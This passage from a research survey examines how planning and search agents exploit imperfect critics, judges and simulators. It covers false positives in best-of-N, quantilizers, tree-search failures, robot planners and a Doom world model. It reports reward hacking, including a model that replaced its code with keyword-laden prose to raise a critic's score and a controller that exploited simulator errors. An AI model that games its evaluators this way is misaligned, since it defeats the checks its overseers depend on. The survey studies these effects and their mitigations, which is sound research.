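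Rao and colleagues found the same drift towards false positives in mathematics on problems that need more attempts. They had the model Qwen3-8B answer each problem up to eight times and accepted any solution whose final answer matched the known one. Three mathematicians with doctorates then graded 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, sorted by the number of attempts needed. With so few solutions per group, the small increase in false positives from the easiest group to the middle one could be chance, but the difference between the easiest and the hardest is very unlikely to be. A false positive here is usually a correct final answer with broken reasoning, which does no harm to someone who needs only the number but matters a great deal if the solution will be used as training data or as a plan.

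Language models that graded the accepted solutions found far fewer false positives than the mathematicians did. In the group with five to eight attempts, the mathematicians put the share of false positives at 49%, while one judge model put it at 24% and another at 13%. If the mathematicians were right, an agent that relied on such a judge to filter its accepted answers would miss at least half of the bad ones.

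### More candidates or more checking?

With a fixed budget, an agent can draw more candidates, use a better model for some of them, or check each one more often. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed this choice on public data from seven benchmarks. Let p again be the share of candidates that are correct and f the false-positive rate, and let t be the chance that the evaluator accepts a correct candidate. The chance that it accepts a random candidate is then s = t × p + f × (1 − p). If the agent submits a random accepted candidate, and counts it as a failure when there is none,

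chance of success = (t × p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one candidate. Success never falls as N grows, as the table above shows. Iyengar also proves that false positives reduce success by at most N × f compared with an evaluator that makes none. With a false-positive rate of 1% and five candidates, the loss is at most five percentage points, so in a small search a fairly good evaluator works nearly as well as an exact one.

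The formula holds for a single task, but tasks differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce a correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With up to 10,000 attempts, a correct answer appears among the candidates for 98% of the problems. Submitting the most common answer gets only about 43% right, so nearly all the remaining errors come from choosing a wrong candidate when a correct one was available.

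Repeated checking helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges. On mathematics problems, replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The increase was proportionally larger for wrong answers, so the vote did not help. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and with 64 candidates it raised success by 4.8 points.

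A filter can also do harm by rejecting good work. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software, one attempt without a filter fixed 32.5% of the faults. When a language model had to approve the repair first, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the agent couldn't try again after the filter rejected a correct repair. With four or more attempts, a strict filter was the better choice.

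Iyengar's method estimates error rates from a small labelled pilot, then picks the allocation with the highest predicted success. On new tasks from the same benchmarks, it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. The pilot typically needs 8 to 64 answers per task whose correctness is known. These are easy to get for programming exercises, but a bicycle light maker cannot run 32 launches to measure how often its critic is wrong.

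### Do stronger models fool their evaluators more?

The two studies of code seem to disagree about whether weak tests are riskier to use with weaker or stronger models. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Iyengar, using the same data, found that the tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs written by stronger models. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, ranking by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking by this acceptance rate.

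Both findings can be true because they are different conditional probabilities. Stroebl and colleagues measured how often passing programs are wrong, while Iyengar measured how often wrong programs pass. Bayes' rule connects the two through p, the chance that a model writes a correct program. Suppose p is 10% for the weak model and 90% for the strong one. Using the measured rates at which their wrong programs pass, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs pass much more often, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more reliable.

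A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs, which weak tests leave out, whereas a weak model's wrong programs often fail immediately.

The strong model's advantage disappears on tasks that both models almost always fail. If each model were correct only 1% of the time and its wrong programs still passed at the same rate, 60% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, and 97% of the strong model's. Nobody has measured whether a rate found on short exercises carries over to such tasks. But someone who has learned to trust a model's accepted answers on ordinary work has little reason to trust its most ambitious plans, where p is low.

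For critics that give graded scores, setting a separate pass mark for each model is a partial remedy, but a test suite has no pass mark to adjust in this way. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model under 19 reward models. With a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When the pass mark was set so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this was true of only 9, which is what chance would produce. The difference had appeared because the larger model's answers, both right and wrong, scored higher.

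### Selecting less greedily

If the top-scored answer is suspect, an agent can decline to insist on it. Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities that favour high scores:

chance of picking candidate i is proportional to exp(λ × score of i)

With λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a way to hedge against the critic's errors. It also introduces a variant, Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. Under the paper's assumptions, this variant's expected score is very close to the highest possible for a given KL divergence, and it has only one setting to tune. On its own, it still exploits the critic's errors when it draws enough candidates, just as best-of-N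 does.

The paper's main theorem is that average true value has at most one turning point as search pressure rises. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls the rise and fall inevitable, which overstates the result, because the theorem also allows a steady rise. A single turning point makes the best setting easy to find, and the paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for it. HedgeTune needs examples with both scores and true values, so it works only where someone can measure true value beforehand. With this setting, the agent gives up part of the gain when the critic is right.

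Soft selection also handles extreme errors badly if it uses raw scores. The evaluator in this example has a flaw that adds at least 100 points to one plan in 1,000, while ordinary scores stay within a few points of zero. With λ = 1, if one of 1,000 candidates gets this bonus, the agent will almost certainly pick it. Lowering λ to 0.05 cuts that chance to about 13% if the bonus is exactly 100, but the agent then chooses almost at random among the ordinary plans, and the average true value of its ordinary picks is only 0.05. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by converting scores to ranks, so that no plan can lead the others by thousands of points.

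An older idea, the quantilizer, relies on ranks from the start. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 as an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of its ordinary proposals. With q = 1%, it might draft 10,000 launch plans, keep the 100 with the highest scores and carry out one at random. In the example with the flaw, about ten of those 100 would be flawed, so the agent would pick a flawed plan about 10% of the time. The expected true value of its choice would be about 1.7, compared with 0 for ordinary best-of-10,000.

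The quantilizer limits expected harm whatever errors the critic makes. It is at most 1/q times as likely to carry out any given plan as a single random draw would be, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary proposals. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, an agent with q = 1% carries out a disastrous plan at most once in 10,000 choices on average. Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, with N in place of 1/q, but on average it picks lower-scoring plans for the same bound on harm. Best-of-16 averages the 94th percentile of scores, while a quantilizer with q = 1/16 averages the 97th.

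The bound is useful only if the ordinary proposals are fairly safe. If 1% of them are disastrous, the bound at q = 1% gives no protection. It also gives no protection if the language model already writes its proposals to please the critic, because the random draw is then biased before any selection. The agent also deliberately passes over its best-scored plan, even when the critic has scored that plan correctly.

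Another approach, pessimism, lowers the scores of answers unlike those in the critic's training data. The critic in the earlier example gives a launch plan a score of x for its aggressiveness, while the true value is x − x²/5 and the training data stop at x = 0.5. Best-of-10,000 picks a plan with x around 3.9 and a true value of 0.86. If we subtract a penalty of 0.2 × (x − 0.5)² from the score of every plan beyond the data, the best-scored plan has x = 3 and a true value of 1.2, close to the maximum of 1.25. If the penalty is five times as large, the agent picks a plan with x = 1 and a true value of 0.8, slightly worse than with no penalty. The right amount of pessimism depends on how wrong the critic is outside its training data, which can't be measured from those data.

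Some versions of pessimism estimate unfamiliarity by training several critics and distrusting answers on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues list such ensembles among the methods that reduce over-optimisation. They cite a paper by Jacob Eisenstein and others, which reports that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it. Iyengar's judges illustrate a possible reason, since an answer that fools six of the eight produces little disagreement. When the critics do disagree, pessimism penalises good unfamiliar plans as well as bad ones, so an agent that uses it will tend to propose launches like those people have already tried.

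## What happens when an agent searches harder over multi-step plans?

Best-of-N uses the critic once, to choose among finished answers. A search over multi-step plans uses it at every step, and each choice limits which plans the agent can still reach. Suppose a beam search keeps at least one workable partial plan with probability 95% at each step, independently of the other steps. After ten steps it still has one 60% of the time, and after twenty steps only 36% of the time. But if the critic rejects a bad step early, the agent doesn't waste the rest of its budget on it. Which effect is larger depends mostly on the critic.

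### How accurate does the critic have to be?

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of using a critic on database queries and school mathematics problems. Re-ranking is best-of-N on complete programs. Iterative correction revises the best program for up to ten rounds. Tree search builds a program piece by piece. The language model completes each partial program several times, and the partial program receives the highest score among those completions.

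The researchers controlled the critic's accuracy by taking one that knew the right answers and reversing its score a fixed share of the time. Tree search did worse than both other methods when the critic was right 80% of the time or less, and overtook them at about 90%. With a perfect critic, tree search got 76.2% of the queries right on the Spider dataset, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

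Taking the highest score among the completions adds its own bias. If five completions are equally good and the critic's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is about 1.16 too high on average. The optimizer's curse therefore affects every branch of the tree, not only the final choice.

The language models used as critics fell short of 90% accuracy on the database tasks. Given one correct and one wrong query, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time, and CodeLlama-13B, a small open model, did little better than chance. In half of the 50 mistakes that the researchers examined, CodeLlama had chosen a query that would not run. They then ran every query, scored those that failed 0, and showed the critic the output of the rest. CodeLlama's accuracy rose from 58% to 84% on Spider and from 49% to 80% on a harder dataset, Bird. Even with the best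 critic improved this way, re-ranking beat tree search by 70.3% to 67.5% on Spider (about eleven questions) and by 23.7% to 21.7% on Bird (about six questions). When a wrong partial program got a high score, tree search kept extending it and hardly tried anything else.

Iterative correction produced a clear case of evaluator exploitation. When CodeLlama both wrote and judged solutions to the mathematics problems, it often ignored the instruction to fix its program and added explanations in English instead. The explanations shared words with the problem, which raised the critic's score, but the program no longer ran. Accuracy fell to 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for the model's first answer without planning. Checking that each program ran raised accuracy to 42.2%.

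The 90% figure is not a general threshold. The artificial critic made its mistakes at random, whereas a learned critic repeats its mistakes on similar plans. The models are also old by 2026 standards.

The size of the search matters as well as the critic's accuracy, because the same critic can help a small search and hurt a large one. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter language models. It measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. With one finished solution per problem, beam search with a critic that grades each step was over 20 points ahead on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With 32, it was about 5 points behind on GSM8K and nearly 30 points behind on MATH, a harder benchmark.

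The loss was largest on the hardest problems, where search should be most useful. With a critic that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, beam search at 32 solutions trailed by 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and 24 points on the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest problems, it trailed by 33 points. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the search found workable partial solutions at some step, but the critic discarded all of them.

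Coverage favours repeated sampling because repeated sampling never discards anything. An agent that has to submit one answer may choose badly among the 32. The result applies directly when an exact checker makes the final choice, as in theorem proving. Soft selection among partial solutions kept a workable one more often, by up to 12 percentage points on unfamiliar problems.

### How much search helps language agents

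Tree search has also brought large gains. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), a web agent explores working copies of shopping, forum and classified-advertisement sites. At each step, the agent opens the most promising page it has found so far, and a language model scores that page using screenshots and the task description. The agent then tries up to five further actions from that page. It stops searching when a page scores above a threshold or when it has examined 20 pages, then returns to the highest-scoring page. Search raised the success rate on the VisualWebArena benchmark from 18.9% to 26.4% with GPT-4o, and from 7.6% to 16.7% with Llama-3-70B.

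The agent has two advantages over WebDreamer. Its critic scores pages that have actually loaded, so no simulator adds errors, and the agent can undo its actions because the sites are copies. The search is also small, at twenty pages.

Later studies varied the size of the search, with mixed results. In two of them, performance rose steadily as the search grew. *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value function on competition mathematics, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used a language model to choose among candidate actions at each step of an agent's task. In *DecoupleSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), an agent that answers questions by looking things up did best with two or three candidate plans per step. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on real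 sites. One version took the most common of its candidate actions, and another had a language model, the arbiter, choose among five candidates.

| Source | What varied | Smallest search | Best result | Largest search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | Simulations, 1 to 128 | about 30% | about 56%, at 128 | about 56% |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, command-line tasks | Actions per step, 1 to 9 | 49.8% | 54.3%, at 9 | 54.3% |
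| Sun and colleagues, HotpotQA questions | Plans per step, 1 to 5 | 35.4% | 38.6%, at 3 | 35.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, majority vote | Actions per step, 1 to 20 | 22.6% | 22.6%, at 1 | 15.1% |
| Lee and colleagues, arbiter | Arbiter calls per step, 1 to 20 | 27.4% | 30.7%, at 10 | 29.3% |

The biggest drop in the table, from majority voting, probably isn't evaluator exploitation, because voting involves no critic. Lee and colleagues suspect that votes for the same action were split because the candidates worded it differently. The arbiter's small drop, four tasks out of 300 in a single run, could be chance. But Lee and colleagues found that an arbiter sometimes overrules a correct choice on which nearly all the candidates agree. Calling the arbiter only when the candidates disagreed worked better and used less compute.

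Sun and colleagues' comparison is more relevant because they varied two kinds of candidates within one agent. Extra candidate plans stopped helping after two or three, but extra candidate search results mostly kept helping up to five, the largest number tested. They suggest that a critic can check whether a document answers a question but has no similarly clear way to tell whether a plan is good. On HotpotQA, the agent answered about 17 fewer questions out of 500 correctly with five plans than with three. That difference could be chance, but similar drops on two other datasets make this less likely.

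*OPTS-TTPO* (2026) tested a tree search whose theoretical guarantee assumes an exact value function. With a learned value function, average results improved at each of five search budgets, but one of the two measures peaked before the largest budget on two of the mathematics benchmarks. Average return improved by only 0.025, compared with 0.119 when actual rewards guided the search.

More expensive planning can also fail to improve results. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested prompting strategies and agent designs on formal problems that need 2 to 30 actions. The most expensive strategies cost 20 to 30 times more but did not raise average success. The paper mainly recommends using a validator to block impossible actions, which were the most common cause of failure.

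### A drawer that stays shut

None of these studies of language agents measures how the critic's errors grow with search pressure while everything else stays fixed. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, did this with simulated robots. Their planner starts from a cloned policy, a controller trained to imitate demonstrations. At every moment, it takes the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 steps and makes 256 noisy copies of it. A small neural network scores each copy. The planner then averages the plans, giving each one a weight proportional to

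exp(score / λ)

The agent carries out the first action of the averaged plan, then repeats the process. The temperature λ sets the search pressure. At λ = 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, many plans contribute to the average. At λ = 0.01, which they call hard search, the best-scored plan dominates the average.

The network learned its scores from pairs of short clips, where a labeller had marked the better clip in each pair. For two walking robots, the labels came from crowd workers. For a robot arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate, they came either from a program designed to make some mistakes or from the two authors, who compared clips without knowing the true returns. The planner predicted the results of its actions with the exact simulator, so prediction errors could not cause any failures. As a control, Bakshi and Bose ran the same planner with the true reward in place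 of the learned critic.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Perfect critic, hard search | Learned critic, gentle search | Learned critic, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 300 human-labelled pairs | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 851 (20 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic pairs | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 707 (18 of 20) | 504 (11 of 20) |
| Plate, 500 synthetic pairs | 1,111 (10 of 10) | 1,139 (10 of 10) | 950 (20 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
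| HalfCheetah (running), 2,000 crowd pairs | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper (hopping), 2,000 crowd pairs | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |

The numbers are true returns, with successful runs in brackets. With human labels, hard search never opened the drawer, although the cloned policy opened it every time without any search. Hard search with a perfect critic also opened it every time, so the failure must come from the learned critic. The hopping robot, however, falls over under hard search even with a perfect critic, because a 20-step plan is too short to include the fall.

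On a third arm task, opening a window, hard search with the learned critic raised returns from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, regardless of how many labels the critic had learned from. More labels made search safe on the drawer task, where 2,000 synthetic pairs gave a return of 948 under hard search, but they did not help on the plate task, where the return was only 319.

### Why an accurate critic failed

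Critics that did well on held-out data, the usual test, did badly in the search. The drawer critic trained on 500 synthetic pairs agreed with the labels on 88% of the pairs Bakshi and Bose held out from training. But on the planner's 256 proposals, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns.

Both numbers can be right because quality varies much more in one set of plans than in the other. The training clips range from skilled movement to wild flailing, so they are easy to tell apart. The planner's proposals are all noisy copies of one good plan. Suppose the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the true values have a standard deviation of 2.5, the critic ranks 88% of pairs correctly. If their standard deviation is only 0.07, the correlation between the critic's scores and the true values falls to 0.07, and it ranks 52% of pairs correctly, barely better than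 chance. In practice, the errors probably grow as well, because the search reaches positions absent from the training clips.

The correlation on the proposals predicted what search would do. For gentle search, Bakshi and Bose derive

gain in true return ≈ √2 × ρ × (spread of true returns) × d

where ρ is this correlation and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. The predicted slope was within 6% of the measured one in eleven of thirteen settings. Over the full range of temperatures, true return roughly followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for text, d × (a − b × d). The walking robots gained at first and then lost. The drawer and the plate lost from the start, while the window gained throughout.

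The critic trained on human labels did best on held-out pairs, at 97%, but worst in the search, probably because the labeller could not rank 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out those 55 pairs and kept the true order for the rest, hard search never opened it. The planner has to choose among very similar plans, so it depends on the comparisons that people find hardest.

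### Why re-planning did not help

Closed-loop planning corrects for unexpected movements of the robot, but the critic keeps the same errors, and each new search can select them again.

Bakshi and Bose found that, with synthetic labels, the drawer critic's estimate of the robot's behavior rose while the true return fell. The arm had moved into a part of the workspace that the training data did not cover, where the critic's scores were too high. This looks like Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal kind of failure. With human labels, and on the plate task, the critic's estimate fell as well. With human labels, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm in front of the drawer's handle. Bakshi and Bose read this second pattern as the optimizer's curse in a loop, in which the planner picks a plan that looks excellent, carries out one action, then searches again and switches to a different plan, so it never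 completes any of them.

### What the planner can guarantee

If the planner knows how widely the critic's errors vary across its proposals, it can work out how much improvement it can count on. Let w be the weight that the planner gives each plan, scaled so that equal weights are all 1. The gain that the critic predicts exceeds the true gain by the covariance between w and the error. A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

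guaranteed gain = predicted gain − σ × s

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and s that of the weights. If the planner picks only the best-scored of N plans, s = √(N − 1), which is about 16 for 256 plans. When scores are normally distributed, the top one of 256 is about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. The guarantee is therefore positive only if σ is less than about 0.18 standard deviations of the scores, which means a correlation of about 0.98 with the true returns. With 10,000 plans, σ must be below 0.04.

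This is the worst case, in which the error falls entirely on the chosen plan. Ordinary errors do less damage, as the Gaussian example with 10,000 candidates showed, so search without a guarantee isn't necessarily harmful. Bakshi and Bose compared hard search with the most cautious rule one decision at a time. Hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but its worst decision in each setting lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of true return. A robot that plans at every step has many chances to make such a decision.

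The cautious rule gives each plan a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and no weight to plans below the cutoff. It searches harder only as long as doing so improves the guarantee. If the scores have no positive correlation with the true returns, no amount of search guarantees a gain, so the rule weights all plans equally.

### Which fixes worked

To estimate σ, Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by true return and counted how often the critic's ranking matched. If c is the share that matched, the estimated correlation is sin(π × (c − ½)). With this calibration, the cautious rule succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return. It was the safest fix in the study, but the robot would have done better on these two tasks without search. On the window task, the rule gave up some of the gain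 from hard search.

A real robot's owner can't look up true returns, so a person would have to rank the pairs. When the author whose labels had trained the critic also ranked the 100 pairs, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because that author and the critic made the same errors. With the other author's rankings, it opened in all 10. Correcting for the many pairs ranked as ties also restored 10 of 10 with the first author's rankings.

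Using five critics and penalizing disagreement among them raised the return on the drawer task with synthetic labels from 504 to 801. With human labels, this method opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs. Critics trained on the same labels share mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose kept the total at 500 labelled pairs but took half of them from clips of the planner's own runs, so the labels covered movements that the planner chose. Hard search then scored 834, and adding the penalty for disagreement raised this to 975, compared with 898 for the cloned policy.

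Bakshi and Bose used small networks and simulated robots, and most of their results come from 10 or 20 runs. They say they used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for the code and the derivations. Still, the drawer result is hard to explain by anything except the critic, given the perfect-critic control.

### Best-of-N in robots

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies robots controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The model proposes up to 75 short sequences of actions. A simulator predicts the result of each, and a fixed rule scores progress and safety. To create an imperfect evaluator, the researchers added errors to the simulator, such as noise in the positions of objects.

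Averaged over 60 tasks and three kinds of evaluator error, choosing from 75 candidates was slightly better than taking the first one. Safe completion rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and the share of runs with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect evaluator, the figures were 49.8% and 4.5%. The errors therefore eliminated about half of the possible gain in safe completion and about four fifths of the possible reduction in safety violations.

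Performance on some tasks got worse with more candidates. When the task was to hand over a soda can, the success rate fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked this example because the effect was strong, and each rate comes from ten runs.

Their more general finding is that a safety check can't remove unsafe actions wrongly predicted to be safe if it uses the same flawed predictions as the score, and a larger search finds more of these actions. They excluded every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the best of the rest. From the same saved situations, this rule selected an unsafe action 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. In each case, the simulator had predicted that the action was safe.

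Soft best-of-N raised safe completion by about four points over ordinary best-of-75 for two kinds of simulator error, but by only about one point for noise in object positions. Adjusting the weights of safety and progress improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

### Game-tree pathology

Researchers found a similar problem in game-playing programs. A chess program that uses minimax looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming that it will choose the move with the highest score on its turns and its opponent will choose the lowest. In 1979, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games, looking further ahead with minimax leads to worse moves, an effect he called pathology. Judea Pearl analysed its causes in a 1983 paper, *On the Nature of Pathology in Game Searching*.

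In a simple model, looking further ahead makes a program's judgments less accurate. Every position allows two moves, and each final position is won or lost independently of the others. An evaluator misjudges 10% of positions at any depth. If 61.8% of the final positions are won for the program, the same share is won at every depth where it is the program's turn. The program misjudges the current position 10% of the time when it evaluates that position directly, 14% when it looks two moves ahead, 19% at four moves, 25% at six and 32% at eight. At each level, one misjudged position can change the result for the position above it, and these mistakes accumulate faster than the extra information corrects them.

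Chess programs nevertheless play better when they search deeper, partly because neighbouring positions are alike. A player who is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead two moves later, whatever the moves. If all the positions two moves ahead have the same true result in the model, looking ahead reduces the error from 10% to between 2% and 4%, because a single misjudgement rarely outweighs the correct judgements. Nau found that pathology disappeared in games where the values of neighbouring positions depend on each other. Another reason, which Pearl pointed out, is that some lines end early in a clear win or loss, which the program can score without error. Chess programs also avoid scoring a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces, where counting material would mislead.

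### What carries over to language agents

A language agent usually has no opponent, so every choice in its search tree goes to the highest-scoring option. In a two-player game, a wrongly high score often has no effect because the opponent can refute the move with a different reply, but the agent's tree has no such check. If a critic wrongly accepts each failing plan with a 10% probability, independently of the others, a tree with 64 failing plans has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one that the critic accepts.

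Similar plans offer less protection against evaluator errors than similar chess positions do in the model, because the improvement in the model depends on those errors being independent. A learned critic that overrates one pre-order campaign will probably overrate similar campaigns too, so comparing many of them won't cancel the mistake.

Language-model agents can get exact results during search, as chess programs do when they find a checkmate. Running a query to see whether it works gives such a result, and this improved critic accuracy more than anything else Chen and colleagues measured. A coding agent can get many exact results during its search, but the bicycle light agent gets few before the launch. Chess programs also know exactly which position each move leads to, whereas the bicycle light agent has to predict the result of each action with a learned simulator.

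The testing method is the part of the robot experiments that transfers best. Developers should measure the critic on the plans their agent is choosing between, not on a mixed set of good and bad ones. The size of the robot effect may not transfer, because a language model's sixteen launch plans can differ far more than 256 noisy copies of one arm movement, which makes the launch plans easier to rank. An agent that repeatedly makes small revisions to one plan is closer to the robot's situation. About 100 ranked pairs are enough to detect a critic that ranks such plans no better than chance, but too few for a precise estimate, since chance alone shifts a correlation near zero by about 0.16 in either direction.

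## Do plans that succeed in a simulated world succeed in the real one?

The robot that pulled at the air in front of a drawer had an exact simulator, so its failures came only from errors in scoring. An agent that plans a product launch or a series of web pages has to predict the results of its actions with a learned model, which also makes errors in prediction.

A wrong transition, meaning a wrong prediction of what an action leads to, can show the agent an outcome it can't reach, whereas a wrong score misjudges an outcome that could really happen. Suppose the launch agent's simulator predicts that lights shipped to Germany go on sale the next day, when in fact customs will hold them because they lack a safety certificate. In the simulation, shops reorder and sales reach 3,000. Improving the critic can't fix this plan, because even a perfect critic would rightly give the outcome a high score,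 since selling 3,000 lights would be a success.

Search makes some of these mistakes matter more than others. If a road map omits a real bridge, a driver who follows the shortest route takes a detour. If the map shows a bridge that doesn't exist, the shortest route will often cross it, and the driver won't be able to get across the river. Similarly, an agent misses an opportunity when a route wrongly looks closed, but it is likely to include a route that wrongly looks open in its plan.

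To look several steps ahead, a simulator usually takes each of its predictions as the starting point for the next, a procedure called a rollout. If each step has a 2% chance of going wrong, a 20-step rollout contains an error 33% of the time and a 50-step rollout 64% of the time. The true figure can be higher, because after one error the simulator continues from a state that may be unlike anything in its training data. But many errors don't affect the result that matters, as when the simulator wrongly guesses the colour of the packaging but the plan depends on whether the lights clear customs.

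### A game without fireballs

The best-known example of an agent exploiting its simulator comes from the video game Doom. In one scenario, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, which the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained two neural networks on them. One compresses each frame into 64 numbers. The other predicts the probabilities of the possible next frames and whether the player dies. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside the resulting simulation, using an evolutionary algorithm that favoured the versions surviving longest.

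In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could extinguish it by moving in a certain way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the real game has no such mechanism. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could exploit the simulator. First, such a policy usually leads to states far from the simulator's training data, where its predictions are wrong. Second, the controller received the simulator's internal state as an input, which is a little like letting a player read the game engine's memory.

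They then varied the simulator's temperature, which controls how random the simulated world is. They trained a controller at each setting and averaged its score over 100 real games.

| Simulator temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

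At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the controller does. The simulator represents the future as a mixture of distinct possibilities, and at this temperature it never switches to the ones in which a monster fires. Any controller would therefore survive almost to the end of the simulation without having to exploit its errors, and this one did no better than random play in the real game.

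At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in training. Tricks that depend on a precise response from the simulator probably stop working when the response is partly random. But the simulated score falls steadily as the temperature rises, so the researchers needed the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting.

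### Plans in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when an agent can avoid this problem altogether. The paper compares policies, which are rules that assign an action, or probabilities of several actions, to every state. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

real value of A > real value of B, but simulated value of B > simulated value of A

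A policy's value is its average total reward, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γ^t for some γ below 1. Whether a simulator is exploitable depends only on how the policies rank by value, so a simulator that overrates every policy by the same amount is not exploitable, however large that amount is.

A small error in the simulator can reverse the order of two plans. Suppose the bicycle light company earns 1 unit of profit in each week it has a working supplier, and γ is 0.99. Supplier A never fails. Supplier B has a 1% chance each week of going bankrupt, which would end the business. The simulator swaps the two suppliers' failure risks.

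| Policy | Real value | Simulated value |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy from A | 100 | 50.3 |
| Always buy from B | 50.3 | 100 |

With a supplier that never fails, the discounted profits add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With a supplier that has a 1% chance of failing each week, each week's profit depends on the supplier having survived until then, so the total is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.3. The agent chooses supplier B and loses half of the possible value, even though each prediction about the following week was off by only one percentage point. The agent would be slow to discover the mistake from experience, because supplier B has a 59% chance of lasting a year without failing.

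The example follows a construction that the paper uses to show how large a reversal can be. Let δ be the simulator's largest error in the probability of any event one step ahead, and let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no policy's simulated value can differ from its real value by more than

h − h / (1 + (h − 1) × δ)

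With h = 100 and δ = 0.01, this is 49.7, exactly the gap in the supplier example. The paper then allows small reversals and rules out only those in which both gaps, the real one and the simulated one, are larger than some tolerance ε. Setting the expression above equal to ε and solving for h gives what the paper calls the safe horizon:

H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

If the tolerance ε is 1, the reward of one good step, a simulator with an error rate δ of 1% has a safe horizon of 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends the horizon only about ninefold, to 101 steps. Greater accuracy extends it more if the tolerance grows with the highest possible total reward. If reversals of up to 10% of that total are acceptable, the same formula gives a horizon of about 12 steps when δ is 1% and 1,100 when δ is 0.01%.

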